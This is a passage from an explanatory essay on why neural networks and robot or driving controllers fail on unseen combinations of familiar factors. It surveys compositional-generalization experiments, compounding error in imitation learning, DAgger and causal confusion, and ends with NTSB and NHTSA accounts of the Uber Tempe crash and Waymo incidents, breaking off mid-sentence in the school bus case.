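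Writing out the steps does not fully solve the problem. Accuracy fell for both types of network when operations appeared at positions in the chain where training had rarely placed them. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested step-by-step networks on pairs built from two operations. One replaced each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet, and the other shifted the whole string by one position. Training covered three of the four possible pairs. Accuracy was 100% on those and 0.01% on the fourth, a double shift. The networks wrote the intermediate steps correctly and then gave a wrong final answer. When training withheld the double letter replacement instead, accuracy on that pair was also 0.01%.

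In another of their tests, the networks learned the two operations in one order and had to apply them in the other. They got every final answer right, but all their written chains of steps were wrong. The order does not affect the result here, so the networks could reproduce what they had learned and still answer correctly. Pruthi and colleagues describe this equivalence, which shows that a correct answer to a new combination can come from an old procedure.

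Results also depend on how an experiment measures success. In *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026), a network had to apply ten withheld pairs of operations to rows of coloured cells after learning each operation separately. The better of two versions coloured 75.5% of the cells correctly but completed only 1% of the rows without error. This difference matters for a controller, because a partly correct action can be as bad as a wrong one.

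Other experiments with chains had much better results. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023), transformers trained on very few chains could carry out exponentially or even combinatorially many new ones, especially if they processed the intermediate results. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, prove that this is possible in principle. If a task consists of T steps and each step is one of D operations, there are Dᵀ tasks, but training on roughly D of them can be enough, apart from logarithmic factors. With ten operations and five steps, training on the order of ten tasks could be enough to learn all 100,000. Their transformers generalized this way on a family of logical functions when the input included examples of the new task and the networks reasoned step by step.

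### Drawing what was never in a picture

Image generators allow a more direct test, because a network that has learned "blue" and "triangle" separately should be able to draw a blue triangle. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) trained generators on 1,500 pictures each of large red circles, small red circles, large blue circles and large red triangles. A small blue triangle differs from the closest training pictures in two of the three factors. A separately trained classifier checked whether each drawing had the requested shape, colour and size.

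They compared a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step using continuous numbers, with MaskGIT, which assembles a picture from a fixed set of numbered building blocks. The table gives the percentage of pictures that were correct in all three factors.

| Generator and instructions | Seen combinations | One factor away | Two factors away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, exact factor values | 97.3 | 99.0 | 96.9 |
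| Diffusion, text | 74.2 | 71.4 | 48.4 |
| Diffusion, text with omissions | 76.6 | 62.5 | 1.6 |
| MaskGIT, exact factor values | 85.6 | 52.4 | 0.7 |
| MaskGIT, text | 84.1 | 52.0 | 1.6 |
| MaskGIT, text with omissions | 85.2 | 19.9 | 0.3 |

Adding and subtracting the four training combinations yields all eight, so the four meet the hull condition of Mahajan and colleagues. MaskGIT still failed, and longer training or a deeper network did not help. Farid and colleagues changed one element of the design at a time and traced most of the difference to the training objective. Networks trained to predict continuous values could recombine factors, while networks trained to choose among numbered blocks mostly could not. Adding a continuous objective to MaskGIT's training removed part of the difference. The researchers can only speculate about the mechanism.

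The rows for text may matter more in practice. After training on descriptions that left out a detail, such as the colour in "a small circle", even the diffusion model almost never drew the small blue triangle. In a related test with incomplete instructions, it typically replaced the requested combination with the closest one in its training data, such as drawing a large red triangle instead of a large blue one. Real recordings seldom come with complete descriptions. A driving log, for example, shows that the car stopped but not that the officer's signal was the reason.

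Some parts are also harder to combine than others. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, trained a diffusion model on three groups of pictures, which mostly showed empty rooms, rooms with only a couch, and rooms with only one other object. They combined what the model had learned about the couch and the other object to generate rooms with both. Such rooms made up only about 1.7% of each training group. Couches and wall paintings sometimes appeared together in the generated pictures. Couches and coffee tables, which cannot occupy the same floor space, never did, and the pictures were badly distorted. The evidence is sample images, without accuracy figures, but it agrees with Nam and colleagues' finding that new combinations cause larger errors where objects interact.

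Such a failure could come from the procedure for combining the parts or from what the network has learned about them. Soiffer and colleagues separated these causes in a simplified setting with points on a plane, where the exact answer is known. They measured how far the generated points were from the correct distribution. The distance was 0.39 with values that a network had estimated from 10,000 examples and 0.11 with the exact values. A correction procedure meant to improve such combinations increased the first distance to 2.82 and left the second at 0.11. The error therefore came from the network's estimates in a region where it had few examples, not from the procedure.

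### More data or more varied data

More varied training data can reduce such failures, as an experiment on SCAN shows. Lake and Baroni trained the same network on different shares of the commands, always with 100,000 examples in total, so a smaller share meant more repetition. Accuracy on new commands was about 5% after training on 1% of the commands (about 210), about 54% with 2%, and about 93% with 4%. Even the smallest set contained nearly all the building blocks. In the 2% set, every simple command in the test, whether alone or joined to another, had also occurred in training, on average eight times. The network thus improved because it was trained on the same parts in more combinations.

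Berlot-Attwell, Carrell and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA*, separated the effect of the training data's variety from that of its quantity in visual question answering, in which a network answers questions about a picture. Their pictures show simple objects that differ in size, colour, material and shape. For each of 29 pairs of properties, such as "rubber" and "cylinder", they removed all pictures and questions that contained the pair and trained networks on up to 560,000 of the remaining examples. They call the difference in accuracy between seen and withheld pairs the systematicity gap.

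More data raised accuracy in general but did not close the gap. In LXMERT, a transformer for images and text, the gap levelled off at 5 to 6 percentage points. A second network, built from separate modules for the parts of a question, showed the same pattern.

The gap did narrow when the two properties had more possible values. Two materials and three shapes allow only six combinations, and for withheld pairs of this type the gap settled at 7 to 14 points. With 16 or more combinations, such as the 24 allowed by eight colours and three shapes, the gap was usually close to zero, even though the training set was no larger and each combination had fewer examples. The junction has only nine combinations if the light can be green, red or dark and the officer can be absent, beckoning or signalling halt. If the driving network behaved like LXMERT, many more hours of footage from the same two kinds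 of junction would do little to narrow its gap.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues point out that every type of pair with 16 or more combinations includes colour, which may be easier to combine than material or shape. The order of the gaps still followed the number of combinations when they compared material with size, which have two values each, but the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of colour from the effect of the number of combinations. The category-viewpoint study provides better evidence about the effect of number because it varied the number of pairings while keeping the factors the same. So does the experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which a robot arm did far better on unseen tasks after training on 16 tasks than after training on four.

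Two papers from 2025 examine whether scale helps models handle new combinations. *Does data scaling lead to visual compositional generalization?*, by Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, finds that vision models handle new combinations better when the training data are more varied, and that more data alone is not enough. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug found in their experiments that more data and larger networks were sufficient, but only if the training tasks covered the space of possible tasks well enough.

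### Why the results disagree

The condition about coverage explains much of the disagreement. Several of the worst failures come from experiments with only two values for each factor or only two operations. Zhao and colleagues trained on three pairs of operations, while the step-by-step networks of Pruthi and colleagues could learn from about 29 of 36 pairs even in the shortest chains. A network can fit three pairs just as well by memorising them as by treating the operations as separate parts. Zhao and colleagues saw similar failures in networks ranging from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. Larger networks seem to make better use of good coverage, but they still seem to need it.

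Coverage cannot fully explain these results. Two image generators received the same pictures and instructions, yet one drew the small blue triangle correctly in 96.9% of attempts and the other in 0.7%. The architecture and training objective must account for that difference. They may also partly explain why Zhao and colleagues' networks failed when trained on three of four pairs, while the diffusion model succeeded when trained on four of eight combinations.

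Results also depend on whether the parts of a task affect each other. A small blue triangle is easy to describe as a sum of independent choices, because changing its colour doesn't change its shape. But a couch and a coffee table affect each other's position, and a halt signal changes the meaning of the green light. Success with coloured shapes is therefore weak evidence that a network would handle the junction. Random letter tables, on the other hand, are harder than most real tasks. Knowing the result of one chain doesn't help predict the result of another, so a network that doesn't write out the steps has nothing to interpolate from.

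### When "unseen" combinations are already familiar

All these comparisons depend on the withheld combination being new to the network. This is hard to guarantee for a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large general collection of text or images. Pruthi and colleagues point out that the contents of such collections are largely unknown, so a high score may mean that the model combined familiar parts or that it remembered the combination.

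Withheld combinations can also end up in the training data of smaller experiments. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues note that an earlier test with the same kind of simple objects withheld certain pairings of colour and shape from the training pictures but left them in the questions. Their own experiment removed the pairs from both. Even so, LXMERT relies on a separately trained object detector, which may already have learned something about shapes and materials.

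One way to avoid the problem is to train a network from scratch on invented material, as Zhao and colleagues did with their letter strings. They also checked that two pretrained language models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, gave random answers to the invented tasks, then fine-tuned them and saw similar trends.

Pruthi and colleagues tested how well Llama3-8B, a pretrained language model, could predict the output of short computer programs. They first measured its accuracy without further training. Then they fine-tuned copies on equally large sets of programs that differed only in how many programs performed the same function as a test program in a different way. Accuracy rose substantially when the sets included such programs, but it barely rose on entirely new functions. The result held when they replaced the function names with random strings, so the model was not just matching names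 to answers. Although the model had seen none of the test programs during fine-tuning, much of its improvement came from familiar functions.

A controller built on a pretrained model may likewise have learned from a traffic code that an officer's signals override the light, even if no picture in its driving data shows the two in conflict. This would help on the road, but in an experiment it would hide the effect of the missing scenes. Pretraining does not always help, however. The pretrained networks of Camposampiero and colleagues generally did worse on withheld combinations than networks trained from scratch.

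### From withheld combinations to open environments

Withholding a combination shows that accuracy drops where experience is missing. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned their networks on data that included some examples of the missing pair. The networks generally learned the pair quickly when it made up 0.015% of that data.

Lack of experience was therefore a cause of these networks' failure, but it was not enough on its own, because other networks succeeded with similar gaps in their training data.

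In laboratory experiments, researchers know all the factors and can list every combination, which they can't do for real roads. Farid and colleagues came closer to real conditions with driving videos from Tokyo. They withheld right turns by day and left turns by night from training, then gave two networks seven frames of a real video and had them generate the next 30. The networks received no labels and had to infer the time of day and the direction of the turn from the frames. The researchers found which of 600 real clips each generated video resembled most, and counted a success if that clip showed the same combination as the original video. Guessing would succeed 17% of the time.

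The diffusion model succeeded in 47% of cases for right turns by day and 43% for left turns by night. The network that chose among numbered blocks succeeded in 18% and 14%, respectively. In 56% of cases, its attempts at left turns by night looked most like right turns by night, so it often kept the time of day but reversed the turn. Turns in daylight are ordinary, and both networks had seen daylight and right turns many times.

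Even in this test, people had to choose the factors. The researchers split the videos by time of day and direction of turn, and counted tunnels as night. Splitting them by rain and the presence of cyclists, for instance, might have produced different scores. Researchers cannot deliberately withhold a combination of factors they haven't thought of, and in open traffic those may be the combinations that matter. The scores also don't measure how often a car would meet a missing combination, and the risk depends on that frequency as well as on the failure rate. A network that fails on one withheld scene in a hundred could still be dangerous if such scenes occur at every second junction.

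## How the error grows when the network is in control

In the experiments with withheld combinations, a wrong answer lowered the score by one point and had no effect on the next test picture. A neural controller works in a closed loop, in which its actions change the inputs it receives next. If the driving network goes at the green light despite the officer's halt signal, a few seconds later the car is in the middle of the junction, with the officer beside it and cross traffic approaching. The recorded drivers were never in that position, so the input now differs from the training data in several ways instead of one. That makes another wrong action more likely, which could take the car further from anything in the recordings.

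### One percent error over a hundred steps

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how quickly such errors can add up. Let e be the rate at which a network disagrees with the expert it imitates, T the number of steps in a run, and the cost of each step a number between 0 and 1. Then

network's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²e.

If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the extra cost would be at most Te. With e = 0.01 and T = 100, T²e is 100 and Te is 1. Each step can cost at most 1, so an extra cost of 100 means every step of the run goes wrong.

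In the worst case, a network with a 1% error rate on the expert's recordings fails at all 100 steps of a run when it is in control. This happens if it errs at the first step of every run and can never recover, even though it would agree with the expert at the other 99 steps in the recordings. Testing on the recordings doesn't reveal this because the expert never made that first mistake, so every later input in them is normal.

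*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a less extreme case, where a network predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. It errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous item. When it uses its own previous output instead, the paper's formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 steps.

The bound assumes that the network starts in the same kinds of situation as the expert, and e is an average over the situations the expert encounters. If the recordings contain no green lights with an officer signalling drivers to stop, that combination does not count towards e, and the measured error rate could be close to zero however the network behaves at that junction.

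T²e is also an upper limit, which a controller reaches only if its mistakes are hard to undo. Ross and colleagues prove a smaller upper limit for tasks that allow recovery. Suppose one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards, and e now measures errors in the situations the controller itself reaches. The extra cost is then at most uTe. With u = 5, this limit is 5 instead of 100. For a car, u is small if the mistake is a slight drift within the lane, but may be close to T if the mistake is pulling out in front of a lorry.

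Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that behavioural cloning can avoid quadratic growth even without this kind of recovery. Their result requires an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation, a network able to represent that behaviour, and the same network weights at every step. Training must also minimise the logarithmic loss, which penalises the network for giving the expert's action a low probability. The guaranteed limit on how far the network falls short of the expert then grows only in proportion to T. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not increase this shortfall relative to the total reward available. The guarantee applies only to runs that start like the expert's, so it does not cover a combination that the expert never met.

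### Steering and other continuous actions

The result of Foster and colleagues suits choices from a list, such as moves in a game. Steering angles and joint movements vary continuously, so a network almost never reproduces them exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors in such actions can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in a system where disturbances die out on their own. The theorem covers controllers whose output changes smoothly with the current input and contains at most a fixed amount of random noise.

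The proof uses two systems that cannot be distinguished using the demonstrations. The correction that stabilises one destabilises the other, so any such controller that imitates the expert well will amplify small errors in at least one system. The junction poses a similar problem, because its recordings fit two opposite rules. In a simulation of the difficult system, doing nothing caused larger errors at first than the learned controllers did, but those errors stopped growing and were smaller than the controllers' errors in the end.

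Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the problem, because such demonstrations include small deviations and the expert's corrections. Another remedy is action chunking, in which the controller predicts a short sequence of actions and carries out several before using a new observation. This reduced the errors in their simulation.

Researchers disagree about how much compounding error matters in practice. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained controllers to fit a leg to a table in simulation. With only 100 demonstrations from a consistent scripted expert, the robot did best when it carried out four actions between observations, which suggests that compounding errors were a problem. With 200 or more demonstrations, it did best when it used a new observation after every action. Compounding error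 therefore seems to matter most when a controller has little relevant experience, which can be the case for an unseen combination even if the data set is very large.

### Cues that always occurred together

A controller can do well in training for the wrong reason and then fail once it acts in a changed setting. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can use the light alone to predict braking very well in recordings of the driver. When the network drives, however, the light comes on only after it has braked, so it may not brake for a pedestrian. A network that cannot see the dashboard has to use the road, and it drives better despite having less information.

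The researchers reproduced this in video games by showing the player's previous action on the screen. Networks trained on these pictures predicted the expert's recorded actions well but played worse. To fix this, they trained one network that could work with different subsets of its inputs, and then chose the right subset by letting it play or by asking the expert about selected situations. Both methods separate cues that always occurred together in the recordings.

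The second experiment used reward instead of demonstrations. In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained on levels with the coin always at the far end. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. The training rewards fitted "get the coin" and "go to the end" equally well. When a small percentage of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent missed it much less often, which is good evidence that the missing combination caused the failure.

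Zeng and colleagues cite causal confusion as a reason most imitation controllers receive only the latest one or two camera frames, since a longer history makes it easy to copy the previous action. Causal confusion can occur even with a short history. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) describes controllers that rely too heavily on readings of the robot's own position. Those readings result from the controller's earlier actions, so its past errors affect its later inputs.

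### World models with a new goal

A similar problem occurs in world models, which a robot can use to plan by predicting the results of many action sequences and carrying out the best one. Nam and colleagues' AnyGoal benchmark tests whether this planning works when familiar positions and actions occur in new pairs.

If the expert always moves towards the block when far from it, a world model can predict the next scene from the current one and ignore the action. In terms of probabilities, the recordings show

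p(next state | state) = Σ p(next state | state, action) × p(action | state),

where the sum runs over the possible actions and the last factor describes the expert's habits. When those habits leave only one likely action, both sides are nearly the same as the prediction for that action. To look for this, Nam and colleagues kept the scene fixed, supplied different actions and measured how much the internal prediction changed. It changed less in situations where the expert's behaviour had been one-sided.

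They then gave models trained on one task a different goal in the same environment. Push-T requires the robot to push a T-shaped block into place, while Avoid-T only requires moving around without touching the block. Insert-Peg and Extract-Peg both involve handling a peg. The table shows the percentage of successful plans.

| World model | Push-T (trained) | Avoid-T (new) | Insert-Peg (trained) | Extract-Peg (new) |
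|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 84.7 | 27.3 | 26.7 | 6.0 |
| DINO-WM | 74.0 | 11.3 | 35.3 | 11.3 |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 84.7 | 85.3 | 70.0 | 24.0 |
| Transformer given true positions | 92.7 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 16.7 |

Avoid-T is easy for a model that receives the true positions, so LeWorldModel and DINO-WM probably fail there because of how they represent images. The Sensorimotor World Model did as well as before. It was also trained to infer which action had led from one scene to the next, which may have kept it from ignoring actions. In Extract-Peg, which depends on contact between objects, every model in the table did much worse than in Insert-Peg. On one cube task with a new goal, however, DINO-WM's success rose from 60.0% to 88.7%.

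Nam and colleagues also prove that a new combination should be harmless when each part of the next state depends on only a few inputs, training has covered all the relevant values of those few inputs together, and the model has learned the dependence correctly. These conditions are easy to meet for an arm moving through free space, because a distant block's position doesn't affect it. When the arm touches the block, both positions matter, so the training data must cover them together.

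### Robots that return to the usual place

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. Many researchers test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks whose test scenes are almost identical to the training scenes. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed those scenes and instructions. Three models that had scored above 90% fell to nearly zero when objects changed places or when the instruction named a different task assembled from familiar parts, though the strongest, pi0.5, still succeeded 38% of the time in one group of tasks with moved objects.

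When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing, the robot arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and grasped at nothing. It also carried out the usual task when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. In another scene, the robot could put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when one instruction combined the two tasks.

Other changes did less damage. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that a later model, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 93.3% of runs with changed backgrounds but in only 31.9% when the robot started from a different position. Some of the benchmark's changes introduce values absent from training, such as a new camera angle, so it does not test recombination alone.

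By late 2026, researchers had begun to identify which cue triggers the old behaviour. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) keeps the scene the same but asks for a different object in it. Three models, including OpenVLA-OFT, went to the object that the robot had handled in that scene during training. Models of the pi family responded to the instruction, but went to where the named object had been in training, not where it was now. In *Ground, Guide, Act* (2026), OpenVLA-OFT was given no instruction and still lifted the original target in 90% of runs, and a second model did so in 92%.

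*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) tests the influence of the scene more directly by removing the object the robot had handled in training. One measure of instruction-following then rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. The familiar object had been drawing the arm away from the requested one, much as the green light outweighs the officer in Case A.

More varied experience helps but does not fully solve the problem. The model in *MemoryVLA++* (2026) succeeded in 73.1% of LIBERO-Plus runs after training only on the standard tasks, and in 82.7% after equally long training that included LIBERO-Plus data. Other methods improve recombination without recording the missing combinations. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) reports substantial gains of this kind for models that had learned every required skill separately. The method in *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raised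 success by up to 56.8 percentage points in simulation and up to 75.0 on a real robot.

These gains suggest that the robots often have the necessary skill but apply it in the wrong place. *Ground, Guide, Act* supports this, since helping the robots reach for and carry objects improved their success without changing the models' weights.

### Left, right and the obstacle between

Some failures that look like missing experience would persist however much data of the same kind the network received. Datres and colleagues describe one such failure, in which the network averages valid actions. If half the demonstrators steer left around an obstacle (−1) and half steer right (+1), the average is 0, which leads straight into the obstacle. A thousand times as many demonstrations would only bring the network's average closer to 0. The controller needs to represent the two options separately, as a diffusion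 model can, and then choose one.

Even a controller that can represent two valid actions may fail to stick to one. In a simulated kitchen, Zeng and colleagues saw a robot approach a light switch, turn abruptly towards a knob and collide. Either movement would have been valid, but the controller received only two frames of history, which was not enough to identify the task it had begun. Human demonstrators remember which task they are doing, but the recordings do not include that memory.

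In the table-leg task, more demonstrations or expert corrections did not remove this type of wavering, but a longer history helped. With 1,000 demonstrations, controllers that received 12 to 20 frames and frequently used new observations reached 93.2% success, compared with 90.6% for the best controller with two frames. The improvement is modest, but the controller also reacts faster because it no longer has to carry out a long series of actions before using a new observation.

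### Situations the inputs cannot distinguish

A network also cannot respond to a difference that its inputs do not contain. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. The car has no input that distinguishes an ambulance from other traffic, so it confidently drives on when it should pull over. Matheson (2019), in *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"*, describes the same case, saying that the ambulance looks like a large white car to the system.

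Ramakrishnan and colleagues define a blind spot as an input for which the controller's action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that produce it. More training in the simulator cannot help, because the ambulance and the white car produce the same input and the car has to respond to both in the same way. Real recordings would not be enough either. If one in ten of these inputs came from an ambulance, the best possible prediction, even with unlimited data, would be a 10% chance that the car should pull over, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits. A sensor that detected flashing lights would remove this uncertainty. A car that already has such a sensor but has never encountered an ambulance could learn what to do from suitable examples.

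To find blind spots, the researchers had a simulated expert play a modified version of a video game or correct the trained agent as it played. The same input could receive both "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels. The method uses these labels to estimate the probability that each input is a blind spot, so that the agent can ask a person for help. A majority vote would hide the danger, since a car that is right nine times out of ten would count as safe. The researchers assume that blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe, such as a vehicle's size.

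The distinction between missing inputs and missing examples also applies to controllers built largely by hand. In *Building Generalization Into Behavior Generation Via Adaptive Compositions of Regularities*, Battaje, Bernhard and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated robot explicit rules about motion and vision and let it combine them based on its sensor readings. The robot, which had to keep a fixed distance from a target, behaved correctly in 16 of 17 conditions that its designers had not planned for, including moving targets and obstacles. In the one failure, it controlled its acceleration but had no measurement of its speed, which the rules could not supply.

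### Learning from the controller's own mistakes

When the inputs are sufficient and the problem really is missing experience, the controller can help to find the situations it needs to learn. Ross and colleagues developed a method for this called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first network learns from the recordings.
2. The network takes control, which leads it into situations that its own mistakes have created.
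3. The expert states the correct action for each of those situations.
4. These examples join all the earlier ones, and a new network trains on the full set.
5. After several rounds of steps 2 to 4, the developers keep the network that performs best in a separate test.

The expert can share control in early rounds, so a poor network does not spend all its time in situations a better one would never reach. With enough rounds, DAgger guarantees an extra cost of at most about uTe plus a constant, where e is the error rate of the best single network on all the situations collected. The guarantee therefore still depends on whether an expert could recover from the network's mistakes.

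Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. A network that learned only from a human player's laps did not improve with more of them, because the laps were all similar and rarely showed how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about 1,000 examples each, the kart no longer fell off.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The ordinary network often got stuck right in front of one, a position missing from the expert's recordings. More recordings did not help. DAgger added that position to the training data with the correct action, and the network learned to get the character free. The character then travelled about 3,000 units per level on average, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300. All methods received the same number of examples per round, so the improvement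 came from the content of the examples.

A practical drawback of DAgger is that an imperfect controller must act before anyone can correct it. On a real road, a safety driver would have to intervene before a collision. DAgger also collects data only from situations the controller encounters. If no officer signals halt at a green light during the test drives, the expert never labels that scene.

### Choosing which combinations to record

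Developers can instead arrange the missing scenes themselves. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, compared ways of choosing scenes for a robot arm, varying factors such as object type and table texture. The L strategy changes one factor at a time from a standard scene, returning to that scene before changing the next factor. The Stair strategy also changes one factor at a time but keeps the earlier changes, so it produces more varied combinations. Both need 1 + N(k − 1) scenes for N factors with k values each. For ten factors with five values each, that is 41 scenes out of nearly ten million possible ones.

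The Stair strategy generally did best in the comparisons. On a real robot, a controller trained on data from such a strategy succeeded in 77.5% of attempts in entirely new environments with unseen combinations, compared with 2.5% for a controller trained without deliberate variation. This comparison shows the value of planned variation as a whole, but does not isolate the effect of choosing one strategy over another. The robot also needed earlier data from other robot projects to recombine factors well.

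Some tasks may need more than this minimum. The robot arm of Wang and colleagues had three factors with four values each, so L or Stair would require ten tasks, fewer than the 16 that covered every pair.

The junction shows why the choice of scenes can matter as much as their number. Both strategies require five of its nine combinations of light and officer. L starts from a green light without an officer and changes only the officer, so it includes a green light with a halt signal. Stair might change the light to red first and then add the halt signal, which gives the three training scenes of Case A. It could then cover every remaining value without showing a halt signal at a green light. Both sets meet the hull condition of Mahajan and colleagues, but only L's includes the scene in which the two signals conflict.

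## Unfamiliar combinations on public roads

Nobody arranges the scenes on public roads, so the evidence about them comes from incidents. In the United States, two federal agencies publish records of these incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and determines their probable cause. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and publishes manufacturers' recall reports, which give the manufacturer's own account of the defect. Recalling a self-driving car usually means updating its software.

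The records concern complete driving systems, in which neural networks may work alongside hand-written rules. One part typically labels objects, another predicts where they will go, and a third plans the car's path. A mistake in an unusual scene may come from a lack of experience, a rule, or the way the parts exchange information.

### A pedestrian pushing a bicycle

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at 45 mph (20 m/s) with a human operator in the driver's seat. Pedestrians, bicycles and wide roads at night are all ordinary, but they are less often combined in this way.

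The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The table, based on the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, lists each label the software gave her and the path it predicted with it.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
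| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and its label, which indicated a likely goal. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, but it assigned no goal to an unknown object and treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

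At 4.2 seconds before impact, the label changed to "vehicle". Each new label cleared the woman's earlier positions, so the software predicted that she would stay where she was. By 3.9 seconds, it had a short history of positions under the new label and predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Both predictions kept her out of the car's path, although she was walking towards its lane.

The software never labeled her a pedestrian. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk either, but it could predict their path from their observed speed as long as the label stayed the same.

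The system could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within these limits, a car at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop. Judging by the logged speeds, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact when the software changed its label to "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction then could still have prevented the collision. When the software first predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 metres remained, too little for the car to stop.

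Even then the car did not brake immediately, because Uber had programmed a one-second delay to avoid violent stops after false alarms. During the delay, the system checked the hazard and the operator could take over. When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the woman within its braking limits. The system sounded an alert, but it was designed to slow down only gradually in that situation. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

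NTSB found that the system did not label the woman a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk, and its design made no provision for people crossing elsewhere. For the crash as a whole, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a different probable cause, which is that the operator was looking at a phone instead of watching the road. Contributing factors included Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking.

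The changing labels look like the wavering form of confusion, and they would be consistent with a network trained on few or no examples of a person walking with a bicycle. But the NTSB's automation report does not describe the training data. Discarding the earlier positions was a design choice, and it could have made the prediction inaccurate for any moving object whose label kept changing.

Uber later replayed the recorded sensor data through newer software and reported that this version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, but it also differed in other ways. The replay suggests that different software could have avoided the crash, but it does not show which change was decisive.

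### One pickup truck, two collisions

A stronger candidate for an unseen combination comes from Phoenix, Arizona. On 11 December 2023, a driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came up behind a tow truck that was pulling a pickup backwards. Towed vehicles normally follow the vehicle in front, but the pickup's front wheels, which were trailing, were turned and held it at a constant angle and off to one side. The tow truck was driving straight along a central turning lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right, where the Waymo was.

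The front left of the Waymo hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 vehicles, Waymo states that the software may have wrongly predicted the motion of a vehicle towed in this way. The report's cause field contains only "NR", for "not reported".

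The second collision suggests that the error was probably systematic, rather than a momentary sensor fault or other bad luck, because two cars with the same software failed in the same scene. The error is equally consistent with a prediction network that had learned from many towed vehicles that all followed the tow truck, and with a hand-written rule that a towed vehicle always follows the tow truck. Waymo described the repair as a new software release, which does not help to decide between these explanations.

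Waymo called the configuration exceptionally rare, which is plausible. But a single odd vehicle can meet many cars from the same fleet in a day, and if those cars share a weakness, each can make the same mistake. If one human driver misjudged the pickup, we would have little reason to expect the next driver to do the same.

### The school bus and two conflicting priorities

A school bus is a familiar sight on American roads. When it stops, flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, other drivers generally have to stop and wait. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car first stopped, then steered right to clear the front of the bus, turned left across it and drove down the other side. It passed close to children getting off the bus,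 then passed the extended stop arm.

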